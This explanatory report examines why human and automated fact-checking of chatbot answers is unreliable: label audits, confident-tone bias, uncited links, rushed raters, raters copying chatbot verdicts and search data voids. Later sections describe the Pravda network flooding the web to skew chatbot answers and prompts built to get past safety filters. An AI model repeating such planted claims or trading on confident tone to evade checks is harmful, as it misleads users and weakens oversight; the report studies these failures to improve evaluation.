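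A grader that finds more errors than people do may also raise more false alarms. In the human audit for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two annotators labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. Where the two gave the same verdict on the web evidence, they confirmed 97% of the grader's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones, so in their view about a third of the apparent problems were not problems. The rate doesn't carry over to OpenAI's grader, which is a different one, but a published error rate depends mostly on the "unsupported" labels.

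A grader's score also depends on which person it is compared with. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025) checked whether YouTube videos supported the medical, economic and general claims for which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited them. One of their graders, GPT-5.2, agreed with the first annotator on 82.4% of 102 claims and with the second on 94.1% of 101 others. Because the two samples contained different claims, some of the gap may be due to chance or differences in difficulty. Most of GPT-5.2's disagreements with the first annotator were over claims that the annotator accepted and GPT-5.2 rejected, which Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute to the grader's stricter view of what counts as an overstatement.

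### Why voting helps less than it should

If one rater is right 75% of the time, an obvious remedy is to ask several and take the majority verdict. With five raters who judge independently, the majority is right when at least three of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² = 26.4%
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 = 39.6%
- all five right: 0.75⁵ = 23.7%

Together these add up to 89.6%. The DeepMind researchers had about as many ratings per sentence, but voting raised accuracy only from 75.1% to 80.6%, a gain of 5.5 points instead of about 15. They counted ties as "inaccurate", which may have lowered accuracy slightly because most sentences in ordinary answers are accurate, but this rule can hardly explain the whole shortfall.

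Uneven difficulty can explain most of the gap. The calculation assumes that each rater has a 75% chance of being right on every claim. If half of the claims are easy, with a 95% chance for each rater, and half are hard, with a 55% chance, the average is still 75%. But a majority vote of five then gets 99.9% of the easy claims right and only 59.3% of the hard ones, or 79.6% overall, which is close to the DeepMind result. The extra votes add little on easy claims, because a single rater is already right 95% of the time.

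In the DeepMind data, human accuracy varied somewhat with the automatic grader's confidence. The human majority was right on only 71.3% of the 280 sentences where the grader's confidence was lowest, and on about 82% of the rest, a figure calculated from the published totals. That difference is much smaller than in the invented example, but the grader's confidence is only a rough guide to what people find difficult.

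Shared errors are the other explanation. Raters who type similar words into the same search engine tend to open the same pages, and if the top result is out of date, several of them will make the same mistake. On such a claim, each rater may be more likely to be wrong than right. If each has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time, and adding more raters lowers that figure.

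The same limits apply to the gold labels. If three trained raters are each right 90% of the time and judge independently, their majority is right on 97% of claims. If they find the same claims hard or rely on the same pages, the gold labels will be less accurate and will tend to be wrong on the claims that crowd raters also get wrong. Adding a few more votes is therefore a poor way to improve the labels. Having someone search differently, or look for evidence against the majority verdict, would probably help more.

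### How many gold labels are wrong

Several research teams have rechecked the labels in published datasets and found a considerable share of them faulty. For most of these datasets, annotators only had to judge whether a given document supports a statement or a summary. That is easier than judging whether something is true, because the evidence is already in front of them.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 items from 14 datasets, some of them on medicine and law. Four language models judged every item and gave reasons. Where at least one model contradicted the human label, three other automatic judges examined its reasoning. Two of the researchers then inspected the 344 items where the reasoning passed. They found 117 labels wrong (6.7% of all items) and another 159 items ambiguous (9.1%). In the remaining 68 cases, the models were wrong.

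These are minimum figures, because nobody inspected the items on which the models and the original annotators agreed, and an automatic filter had already removed about 42% of the original material, mostly as ambiguous or impossible to verify. But the inspectors had to judge whether a model's reasoning was correct, and fluent arguments may have persuaded them too often. They also found the work hard. Each item took about four minutes, and the two inspectors agreed on only 52.4% of the items in the first round.

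One ambiguous item came from a football report that called Manchester United both "United" and the "Red Devils". A model treated both names as the same club and judged the statement supported, but an annotator who didn't know the nickname could reasonably have said the opposite. The same could happen with an annotator who didn't know that acetaminophen and paracetamol are the same drug. Seo and colleagues also found items where the answer depended on rounding, such as 1,000.3 in the document and 1,000 in the statement. Most of their corrections changed "not supported" to "supported", so the original annotators in this set rejected supported statements more often than they accepted unsupported ones.

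Other audits looked for errors that raters had missed and found many. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) re-examined summaries of documents, each of which annotators had labelled as a whole. By the usual rule, a summary is faithful only if the document supports every sentence in it. Five language models checked the sentences one by one. In the four datasets, 2%, 7%, 14% and 40% of the summaries that annotators had called faithful contained at least one sentence that all five models rejected. A person then read 78 of the rejected sentences and confirmed 61 as errors. The confirmed share ranged from 50% to 89% across datasets, but the samples were small, with only 10 sentences in one dataset.

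Zhang and colleagues suggest that annotators form an overall impression and accept a summary when most of it is right. If so, human labels should follow the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than the worst one. They did so for all five models in two of the datasets, and for three of the five in the other two. This evidence is mixed, but the explanation is plausible, and it would matter a great deal for a long medical answer in which only the sentence about the dose is wrong. Having raters judge each sentence separately should help, although the researchers found signs of the same tendency within sentences that contain several claims.

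*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a similar check of DeFacto, a dataset of summaries with human explanations of their errors. A language model proposed as many possible errors as it could, and people decided which were real. Of 500 summaries that the original annotators had labelled consistent with their source, 128 (about a quarter) contained an error. The new annotators agreed with each other on 88% of a sample of 150 items, but in some cases they could not tell whether a proposed error was real.

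Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) took more care to keep the AI from influencing the people checking the labels in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*. Two of them re-labelled every item on which a group of language models contradicted the original label. They saw neither verdict while re-labelling, and then discussed the items on which they differed. Among the 640 items from four datasets, the share of wrong labels ranged from 6.2% to 21.2%, depending on the dataset. In one error, an annotator had rejected the statement that Hillary Clinton was the nominee in 2016, although the source text said so directly.

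These audits also give a way to judge the 76 to 19 result for SAFE. The percentages published by Nahum and colleagues imply that the language models were right in 28% to 62% of their disagreements with the original labels, depending on the dataset. Among the 344 items in *Verifying the Verifiers*, the models were right in 34% and wrong in 20%, and the other 46% had no clear answer. The ratio should be expected to vary, because the models, tasks and ways of choosing items all differed. But an AI system's disagreement with a human label is much weaker evidence of a human mistake than the SAFE figures suggest, and a re-examination that doesn't allow "ambiguous" as a result will make either the AI or the human raters look more accurate than they are.

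Factcheck-Bench, the dataset with the eight-step procedure and discussion between annotators, also has faulty labels. Huang and colleagues' automatic checker matched 82.0% of its labels. They had people re-annotate a sample of the disagreements without seeing the earlier verdicts, and attributed many of them to ambiguous claims or doubtful labels. After correcting for this, they estimated the checker's accuracy at 93.0%. The same exercise on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, raised the estimate from 84.6% to 94.7%. Because they examined only disagreements, the correction could only raise the checker's estimated accuracy.

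The proposed remedy is to keep gold labels open to revision. When an AI system disagrees with a label, it must submit its evidence, and a specialist decides whether that evidence is better than the reasons on file. Working alone, the specialists scored 60.8% on hidden claims with known answers. After three rounds of review with successively stronger AI systems, they scored 90.9%. The first labelling took about two-thirds of their total time, and the three reviews took only the remaining third because fewer claims were in dispute each time. Counted by individual decision, the specialist and the AI system were both wrong on 11.2% of the known-answer claims, and the specialist corrected none of these.

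## Why do raters miss errors they could have found?

Even specialists missed many of the errors that Huang and colleagues planted for *DeepFact*, although a careful reader with the right papers could have caught them. Misleading search results explain some failures of this kind, but raters also accept false claims that one good search would have exposed. The way chatbots write and the way companies organise raters' work both contribute.

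### A confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They had five language models answer how-to questions, write product descriptions and summarise news articles. They used hidden instructions to request some answers in a cautious, uncertain tone, some in an authoritative, persuasive tone, some in short, simple words and some in technical language. A fifth set had no style instruction. The five sets contained 1,500 answers in total, or about 300 per style.

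Crowd raters from Prolific marked whether each answer contained any of seven kinds of error. The researchers instructed them to check Wikipedia or Google for factual errors. Since a style instruction can also change how many mistakes a model actually makes, the researchers labelled 300 of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style | Answers with a factual error, according to crowd raters | Answers with a factual error, according to the researchers |
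|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd raters reported fewer errors than the researchers in every style. The error rate they reported was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, but only about one eleventh of it for assertive answers. Whether the language was simple or complex made little difference to what they reported.

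The researchers' percentages correspond to only 14 errors in 57 assertive answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones. That is enough to show that the crowd missed most errors in assertive answers, but too little to measure the effect of tone precisely. The evidence that the crowd misses more errors in assertive answers than in ordinary ones is weaker still, because the gap was already 16 percentage points without any style instruction, against 22 for the assertive style. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

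The models date from 2023 and include Llama 2 and Falcon. Current chatbots make far fewer errors, so the percentages are out of date. However, readers may well still trust a confident tone. If anything, a rater who has read twenty correct answers in a row has less reason to look up the next one.

### First impressions

In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues studied how much factual errors affect the single score people give an answer. One group of crowd raters marked ten kinds of error in 900 answers, and a different group scored the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers fitted a Lasso regression, a statistical model that predicts the score from the errors and drops any kind of error that adds little to the prediction. The weight on each remaining kind of error is the expected fall in the score when an answer contains it.

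Six of the ten kinds of flaw kept a nonzero weight. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest weight, while factual errors and misstatements of what the user had written had much smaller ones.

Overall scores carry little information about accuracy, but this doesn't prove that people care little about truth. The error labels came from crowd raters, who probably missed most of the factual errors, and people can't mark an answer down for an error they haven't noticed. Whatever the reason, a company that trains a model on overall scores can end up rewarding persuasive errors.

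The researchers also included "distractors", answers that a model had written to a different request. For example, a request for a product description might be paired with a recipe for sloe gin. Raters scored the distractor lower than the answer beside it more than 97% of the time, so they were clearly paying attention. The instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request, and an irrelevant answer can still be accurate. Even so, raters reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the distractors.

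Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an opinion of an answer early and then see errors that fit that opinion. The factual errors have another possible explanation, since a rater who sees a news summary without its article lacks the easiest way to check it. But that wouldn't explain the extra contradictions, which a rater can judge from the answer alone.

A good first impression could lead raters to miss errors, just as a bad one can lead them to report errors that aren't there. Quality scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), but it is unclear whether assertiveness raised the scores, because better answers may simply sound more assertive. Asking about specific errors seems to help somewhat, since raters who checked for the listed errors before scoring an answer gave scores that followed those errors more closely. Raters still agreed least about factual errors. Agreement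 was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance much as kappa does.

### Citations

Many chatbots now search the web and attach links to their claims. A link should make an error easier to find, because the rater only has to open it, but it can also make a claim look as if someone has already checked it.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this on a public website where visitors asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed chatbots with web search, and could vote for the one they preferred. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, the site collected 12,652 votes on 13 models, all much newer than Llama 2.

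The researchers analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength, s, and estimates the chance that a voter prefers answer A to answer B as 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + βd)). Here d is the normalised difference between the answers in some feature, and β measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. Voters tended to prefer longer answers (β = 0.33) and answers with more citations (β = 0.21).

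For about 800 conversations, a language model then checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations (β = 0.29) and irrelevant ones (β = 0.27) improved a chatbot's chance of winning by similar amounts. Between two equally strong chatbots, a one-unit advantage in either kind would raise that chance from 50% to about 57%. Some irrelevant citations led to pages on a loosely related subject, and others to pages that said something slightly different from the claim. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

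Voters therefore seem to reward citations without opening them, though Miroyan and colleagues stress that they found only correlations. Broader answers usually have more citations of every kind, and voters may have liked the breadth. The voters were also choosing between answers to their own questions, and nobody had asked them to check facts. Paid raters told to open the links should do better if they have enough time.

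Answers that cited social media or community platforms such as Substack also won slightly more often, while those that cited Wikipedia won less often. After reading some of the losing answers, the researchers thought this was probably because Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question and updated too slowly for questions about news. These are sensible reasons to prefer one answer over another, but they have little to do with whether its claims are true.

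### Minutes per answer

The three-minute deadlines Alba reported in 2023 were for whole answers. A rater checking an answer with 11.3 claims, the average in the Japanese study, would have about 16 seconds for each claim. At the lowest wage Alba reported, $14 an hour, three minutes of work cost 70 cents, while Niwa and colleagues paid an annotator $2.50 for a single claim.

Academic studies can be just as hurried. Hosking and colleagues paid raters 60 pence to check a pair of answers, a median of more than £13 an hour, so the typical rater spent less than 2.8 minutes checking both answers for seven kinds of error. Lack of time may explain some of the apparent effect of tone, because a rater who can manage only one or two searches will look up whatever sounds doubtful, and nothing in an assertive answer sounds doubtful.

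Contractors say their employers push them to go faster. Ed Stackhouse, who rated Google's AI answers for the outsourcing firm Appen, wrote to the US Congress in 2023 that the pace could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". He told Alba that an automated system flagged raters who took too long. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. Appen did not respond.

A similar complaint appeared in September 2025, when the *Guardian* spoke to a rater who felt pressure to work faster on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that she had imagined someone sitting in their car after the diagnosis, searching for the text she was editing. Google replied that raters provide outside feedback that helps to measure its systems but does not directly affect its models. Even if the feedback is used only for measurement, an error that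 a hurried rater misses makes the system look more accurate than it is.

Better-paid work can have the same problem. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, from October 2026, a communications specialist describes a project for a leading AI laboratory. The client sharply cut the time for each task, and she received no pay for tasks that ran over. Grading criteria kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about them. On these terms, a rater who finds a suspicious claim in the last minute loses the pay for that task if checking it takes too long. Researchers have tested bonuses for correct verdicts, which might encourage more effort but would not give raters more time.

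These reports rely on a small number of contractors, mostly anonymous, and people with complaints are more likely to talk to reporters. None of them measured how many errors raters missed. The reports are good evidence that some raters work under severe time pressure, and given the arithmetic, it is hard to believe that the pressure doesn't affect accuracy.

### Questions outside the rater's field

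A rater who doesn't know a subject also has trouble deciding what to look up. Oncologists usually calculate the dose of cisplatin, a drug for bladder cancer, from the patient's body surface area, for example 70 mg per square metre. If a chatbot wrote "70 mg per kilogram" instead, the dose for a 70 kg person with a body surface area of 1.8 square metres would be nearly 40 times the intended one. A rater could find the mistake in any prescribing guide, but one who has never seen a chemotherapy dose would have no reason to check the unit, because both look normal to them.

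In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had changed its rules for contractors at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic who rated Gemini's answers. Under the old guidelines, they were supposed to skip tasks for which they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or mathematics. Under the new ones, they had to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they did not know the field, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form.

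Google told Engadget that raters also judge style and format, and that the new wording should not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy because raters were to rate only what they understood. That is reasonable if someone reads the raters' notes and sends the medical content to a doctor. If only the rating is kept, a good mark for clear layout could easily be mistaken for a judgement that the dose is right.

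Experienced raters also cost more. According to Outlook Business, WIRED reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic first paid its "super raters" $28 to $32 an hour and later hired new ones through other contractors for $18 to $22. Generalist raters earned less, even as their tasks became more complex. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* (2025), Google said these people worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors.

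AI companies have since hired many more specialists. Mercor, a recruitment company whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, took on more than 30,000 contractors in 2025. It offers dermatologists up to $250 an hour, according to *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a January 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She asks chatbots questions based on real cases and looks for answers that could mislead or alarm a patient.

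Mercor's experts grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that they write with colleagues in their field. A rubric can list what a good answer must include, so graders can use it to catch omissions that they would miss by checking claim by claim. They are less likely to catch errors that the rubric's writers did not foresee.

Such experts are far better able than the Bard contractors to notice a wrong unit. But the specialists in *DeepFact* were also working in their own fields. Knowing a subject helps a rater see which claims look odd, but even an expert has to open the source to check the rest.

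### Verdicts from a chatbot

Some contractors save time by using another chatbot to critique the AI's output. A Mercor spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had caught some of them doing this, Mint reports. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to prevent it.

Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects. One admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Another said that colleagues did it "all the time" and that many had been fired for it. Mercor, which had employed two of the three, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit this and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it.

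These accounts don't show how common the practice is, and the projects covered many kinds of rating besides fact-checking. Dismissals include only the people reviewers caught, and catching them is difficult. Under one internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers may not use AI-detection tools, which it describes as unreliable, and must judge the overall pattern of a person's work. They look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI, and tasks finished very quickly. The first two signs appear only in written comments, so they can't help when a rater submits only a verdict such as "accurate". Speed is a poor sign when deadlines are short, because honest raters also work quickly.

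Copying a chatbot's verdict is especially harmful because it makes raters' errors coincide with those of the model they are checking. Chatbots learn from much of the same text, and those with web search often read the same pages. If an outdated filing deadline appears on many legal websites, the chatbot that wrote the answer may repeat it, and the chatbot that the rater consults may confirm it. An automatic grader may well accept it too, so all three can make the same mistake despite appearing independent.

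An invented example shows how copying from a chatbot affects agreement between people and an automatic grader. Suppose each claim has two possible verdicts, the grader is right on 85% of claims, and people working alone are right on 75%, with errors independent of the grader's. Some people secretly copy their verdicts from a chatbot that makes exactly the same mistakes as the grader, and these copies make up a share c of all verdicts. People then agree with the grader on all of the copied verdicts and 67.5% of the others, so total agreement is 0.675 + 0.325c.

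| Share of copied verdicts | People's accuracy | Agreement with the grader | Grader's errors that people catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 67.5% | 75% |
| 30% | 78% | 77.3% | 52.5% |
| 60% | 81% | 87% | 30% |

As raters copy more, their accuracy and their agreement with the grader both rise, but they catch fewer of the grader's errors. A company that looked only at accuracy and agreement would conclude that its raters were getting better. Real chatbots share only some of their mistakes, so the true effect is probably smaller, but it goes in the same direction.

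Ordinary careless work is easier to deal with. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Random choices lower agreement with other raters, and a majority vote can outweigh them if most raters do the job properly. Hidden test questions with known answers will also expose someone who guesses, but they are much less likely to expose someone who copies from a good chatbot, because the chatbot will usually get those questions right.

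## Which claims cannot be settled by looking them up?

Professional fact-checkers also leave some claims undecided. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, hired fact-checkers from leading American news organisations to judge popular articles soon after publication. In the first of their five experiments, "could not determine" was the most common verdict for 16 of 155 articles. Across the experiments, the fact-checkers' Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.42.

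A checker paid $10 is unlikely to do a day's research, so more effort might have settled some of those 16 articles. That depends on what prevented the check, so the table below sorts claims by obstacle. Five of its examples come from questions people had asked chatbots, which *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) reused to test AI search tools.

| What blocks the check | Example | What would help |
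|---|---|---|
| The source is closed or private | Did members of the US administration take part in insider trading? | Money, if the source is for sale; otherwise an investigator with legal powers |
| The event is too recent | Where will next week's free rave in Watertown, Massachusetts, take place? | Time, or a phone call |
| The answer changes with date or place | Who is the current US ambassador to Israel? | A few minutes, once the rater knows the date |
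| Evidence is thin or experts disagree | Does taping the mouth shut at night change the jaw? | Expertise, but only to describe the state of the evidence |
| The evidence needs expert interpretation | Is bacon as dangerous as smoking? | Expertise |
| Nobody has done the experiment | Do drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats save lives after a heart attack? (asked in 1985) | Years of work and the budget of a clinical trial |
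| The claim is a forecast or a counterfactual | How much will the sea rise in ten years? | Ten years; for a counterfactual, nothing settles it completely |
| The answer depends on the user | Can I take Zofran and bisacodyl together? | Asking the user, then expertise |

### Evidence that is private, too new or out of date

Public records can show that an official sold shares on a certain day. They rarely show what the official knew at the time, and an accusation of insider trading depends on that. A rater can check the sale but should neither accept the accusation nor mark it false.

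Even well-funded experts can be denied the evidence they need to check a claim. In 2009, researchers at Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, began asking the drug company Roche for the complete reports of its trials of Tamiflu, a flu drug that governments were stockpiling. They did not get the full set until 2013. In their 2014 review, they concluded that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day and found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. A rater checking in 2009 whether Tamiflu reduced admissions would have found published research supporting the claim.

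Claims about very recent events are hard to check because nobody may have written about them yet. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, had two language models write 92 news stories containing errors and then judge the claims in them. One invented story described a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts. A rater who finds no coverage of it can safely reject the claim, because news outlets would have covered a real eruption. Finding no mention of the Watertown rave, which comes from another of these stories, is little evidence against it, because a small event in a local park may never make the news.

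When the researchers gave GPT-4 search results for each claim, it left far fewer claims undecided but also gave more wrong verdicts, partly because some of the pages were irrelevant or poor. It still tried to give a verdict when the search returned nothing. Newer models may well do better, but a person who has to choose a label before the task closes is also tempted to give a verdict without enough evidence. Many of these claims would be settled within a week, but raters usually have to decide sooner.

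Claims that change with date or place are easier to check, as long as someone tells the rater which date and place to use. One question in the Allaham and Diakopoulos set was whether children should get their second measles vaccine early during an outbreak. American children usually get it between the ages of four and six, but doctors can give it as soon as 28 days after the first dose, and local health officials may recommend this in an outbreak. England moved its routine second dose from three years and four months to 18 months in January 2026. An answer that was right for an English family in 2025 could therefore be wrong a year later, and an American rater might not notice.

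### Evidence that is thin, technical or missing

The few trials of mouth taping are small and mostly concern snoring and sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. If a chatbot claims that taping reshapes the jaw, a rater can find that good evidence is lacking but can't show that the claim is false. Specialists may also disagree even when there is plenty of evidence, as doctors often do about treatment.

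Some claims have an authoritative source that is easy to find and easy to misread. In 2015, the World Health Organization's cancer agency put processed meat in Group 1 of its classification, which already included tobacco smoke. A rater could take this to support the claim that bacon is as dangerous as smoking. But the groups describe how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, not how many cancers it causes. The agency published an explanation, so a rater who kept reading could avoid the mistake, but most technical documents have no such explanation. A lawyer deciding whether a court case supports a legal proposition has a similar problem. Extra time helps less than one might expect, because a rater who has misread a source usually thinks the check is finished.

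In other cases, the experts are wrong as well. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. A rater at the time would have found respected specialists in favour of the treatment. Then a large American trial compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. In 1989, the researchers reported that more than twice as many patients had died on the drugs as on the placebo. A rater could not have learned this by reading before the trial, though a careful one might have noticed that nobody had yet done such a trial.

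### Forecasts and facts about the user

If the sea keeps rising at the recent rate of about 4 mm a year, it will rise by about 4 cm in ten years. A rater can check that arithmetic, or check that a chatbot has quoted a scientific projection correctly, but can't yet check whether the forecast will come true. Journalists sometimes rate forecasts anyway. In 2008, the American fact-checking site PolitiFact rated as "True" Barack Obama's promise that people who liked their health plan could keep it. In 2013, it named the same promise its "Lie of the Year", as IVN's *How reliable are fact check sources?* recounts. The first verdict may have fairly described Obama's proposal, but it could not account for the plans that insurers would cancel after the proposal became law.

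A rater can check many forecasts by waiting, but not claims about what would have happened under different circumstances. Another user asked what effect President Trump's tariffs were having. The effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the tariffs, and nobody can observe the latter. Economists estimate the effect, for example by comparing goods covered by the tariffs with goods that are not. A rater can find out whether an estimate comes from a serious study, but estimates from two serious studies may differ.

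Checking the answer in the last row of the table requires the user's medical history. Zofran treats nausea, and bisacodyl is a laxative. Many people could take both without trouble. But Zofran can disturb the heart's rhythm, particularly in people with low potassium, and heavy use of laxatives can lower potassium. The user doesn't mention their heart, other drugs or how long they have been taking the laxative. Without this information, a rater cannot judge whether "yes, you can" is true for this person, only whether the answer includes the relevant questions or warnings.

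A single label such as "not enough information" hides these differences. If raters also recorded the obstacle, a developer could buy access to a database for one claim, repeat the check on another a week later, and send a third to a specialist. The developer could also identify claims that raters should not have been asked to settle.

### When searching makes things worse

A search can turn up pages that confirm a false claim, which is more misleading than finding no answer. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) use that term for search queries on which little relevant material exists, or only deeply problematic material. Search engines return the best match they have, so when good pages are missing, bad ones can rise to the top, where most people stop looking. On Bing, fewer than 3% of queries led to a click on the second page of results.

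Before November 2017, almost nobody had searched for Sutherland Springs, a small town in Texas, and there was little to find about it, which made it a "data void". That month, a gunman killed worshippers in a church there. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit were trying to link him to "Antifa", the far-left movement, because they knew that anyone searching would find little else. *Newsweek* then ran a headline that attributed the false claim to far-right media, but search results cut the headline short, so readers saw the claim without the attribution. A rater who checked the claim that afternoon would have found it under the name of a well-known magazine.

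Aslett and colleagues showed Americans popular news articles, usually within two or three days of publication, and asked whether the central claim was true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. They told some participants to search online first. They treated the most common verdict among professional fact-checkers as correct. The table shows how many percentage points searching added to the share of "true" ratings.

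| Experiment | Comparison | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People told to search, against a separate group | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | The same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | As in experiment 2, with the same articles some months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | The same people before and after, on COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
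| 5 | People required to search, against a separate group | +10.7 | +15.0 |

In the first experiment, about 30% of ratings without the instruction accepted a false article, so a 5.7-point increase is a relative rise of 19%. The effects on false articles are small by the usual standards of psychology, between 0.12 and 0.21 standard deviations, but they appeared in all five experiments. In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false changed their verdict to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly accepted it changed to "false".

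Raters may still have reason to search despite these results. In the first experiment, searching made people more likely to accept both true and false articles. If it had the same effect on a rater with 80 true claims and 20 false ones, the rater would accept about six more true claims and one more false one. Overall accuracy would rise, so the extra missed error could easily go unnoticed. Searching may therefore still be the wrong choice for a rater whose main job is to catch dangerous mistakes.

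In the fifth experiment, the researchers recorded people's Google results through a browser plug-in to find out why searching misled them. Searches about false articles brought up at least one unreliable news site for 38% of people, against 15% for true articles. Results varied greatly with the wording of the search. When people pasted in the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of their searches returned an unreliable site, against 21% for other searches. One article blamed COVID-19 rules for an "engineered famine", and 63% of searches containing both words returned an unreliable source, while none containing "famine" without "engineered" did.

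Belief in false articles rose among people who saw low-quality search results but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This fits the explanation that poor results increased belief, but the researchers didn't assign the results at random, and the people who got poor ones may have differed in other ways. The participants were also members of the public, not paid raters, and they used search engines as they were between 2019 and 2021. The gold labels are another weakness. When the researchers kept only the articles whose label would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their verdict, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of the four experiments.

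Searching can also work as intended. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after looking for information online, and their average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Perhaps the subject had plenty of good coverage by then. But time alone does not guarantee this, because the effect in Aslett and colleagues' third experiment was almost as large months after publication as at first.

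The most useful finding for raters is probably that pasting a chatbot's sentence into a search engine, though the quickest way to check it, favours pages that use the same phrases. Searching for the topic instead, for example "famine risk this winter", gives the rater a better chance of finding someone who disagrees.

### Falsehoods written for chatbots

Some publishers may be filling data voids to influence AI systems. In February 2024, a French government agency exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. The network, usually called Pravda, published more than 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a European language model whose developers filtered such sites out of its training data. Few people seem to read the articles. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, argued that the network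 tries to spread its claims by influencing the answers of AI models "rather than by targeting human readers", as quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). This tactic is known as LLM (large language model) grooming.

NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a far lower rate. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots several times each, from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, mostly while questioning or rejecting the claim. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and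 for counting answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation.

All 34 citations came from narrow prompts about details that hardly any other site covered, such as supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the citations better than successful grooming does. The evidence supports them on how common the problem is, although 13 English prompts are a small sample. But the two explanations are compatible, because someone who publishes thousands of articles on a subject nobody else covers is exploiting a data void. A rater who searches for that subject will find the articles whatever the publisher intended.

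Even if only a small share of an assistant's citations are to unreliable sites, the chance that a conversation includes at least one can be much higher. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, gave 100 claims to four AI assistants and looked up the credibility of the sites they cited. Only about 2% of GPT-5's rated citations were to sites with low credibility, but it cited an average of 20 sources per conversation, and 15% of its conversations contained at least one disinformation site. Perplexity cited about six sources per conversation, and 3.5% of its conversations contained a disinformation site. Together, the four assistants cited about 130 disinformation sources on the war in Ukraine, roughly three-quarters of them linked to Russian propaganda outlets. A rater who checks an answer by opening a few of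 its links could well open a disinformation site.

Language models have also made such networks cheaper to run. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examines one with 84 websites. On 50 of them, at least one article contained text left over from the instructions to the model that wrote it. One leftover was a note saying that the article had talked about Vladimir Putin positively. An attentive rater would spot such text, but most of the articles don't contain any.

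### When a model's error comes back as evidence

Web pages can mislead a rater even when nobody means to deceive. Circular confirmation happens when someone publishes a model's error and a rater, or another model, later finds the page and treats it as evidence. Circular confirmation predates chatbots. In 2008, an American student added the invented nickname "Brazilian aardvark" to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. Newspapers repeated it, and Wikipedia then cited one of them as its source.

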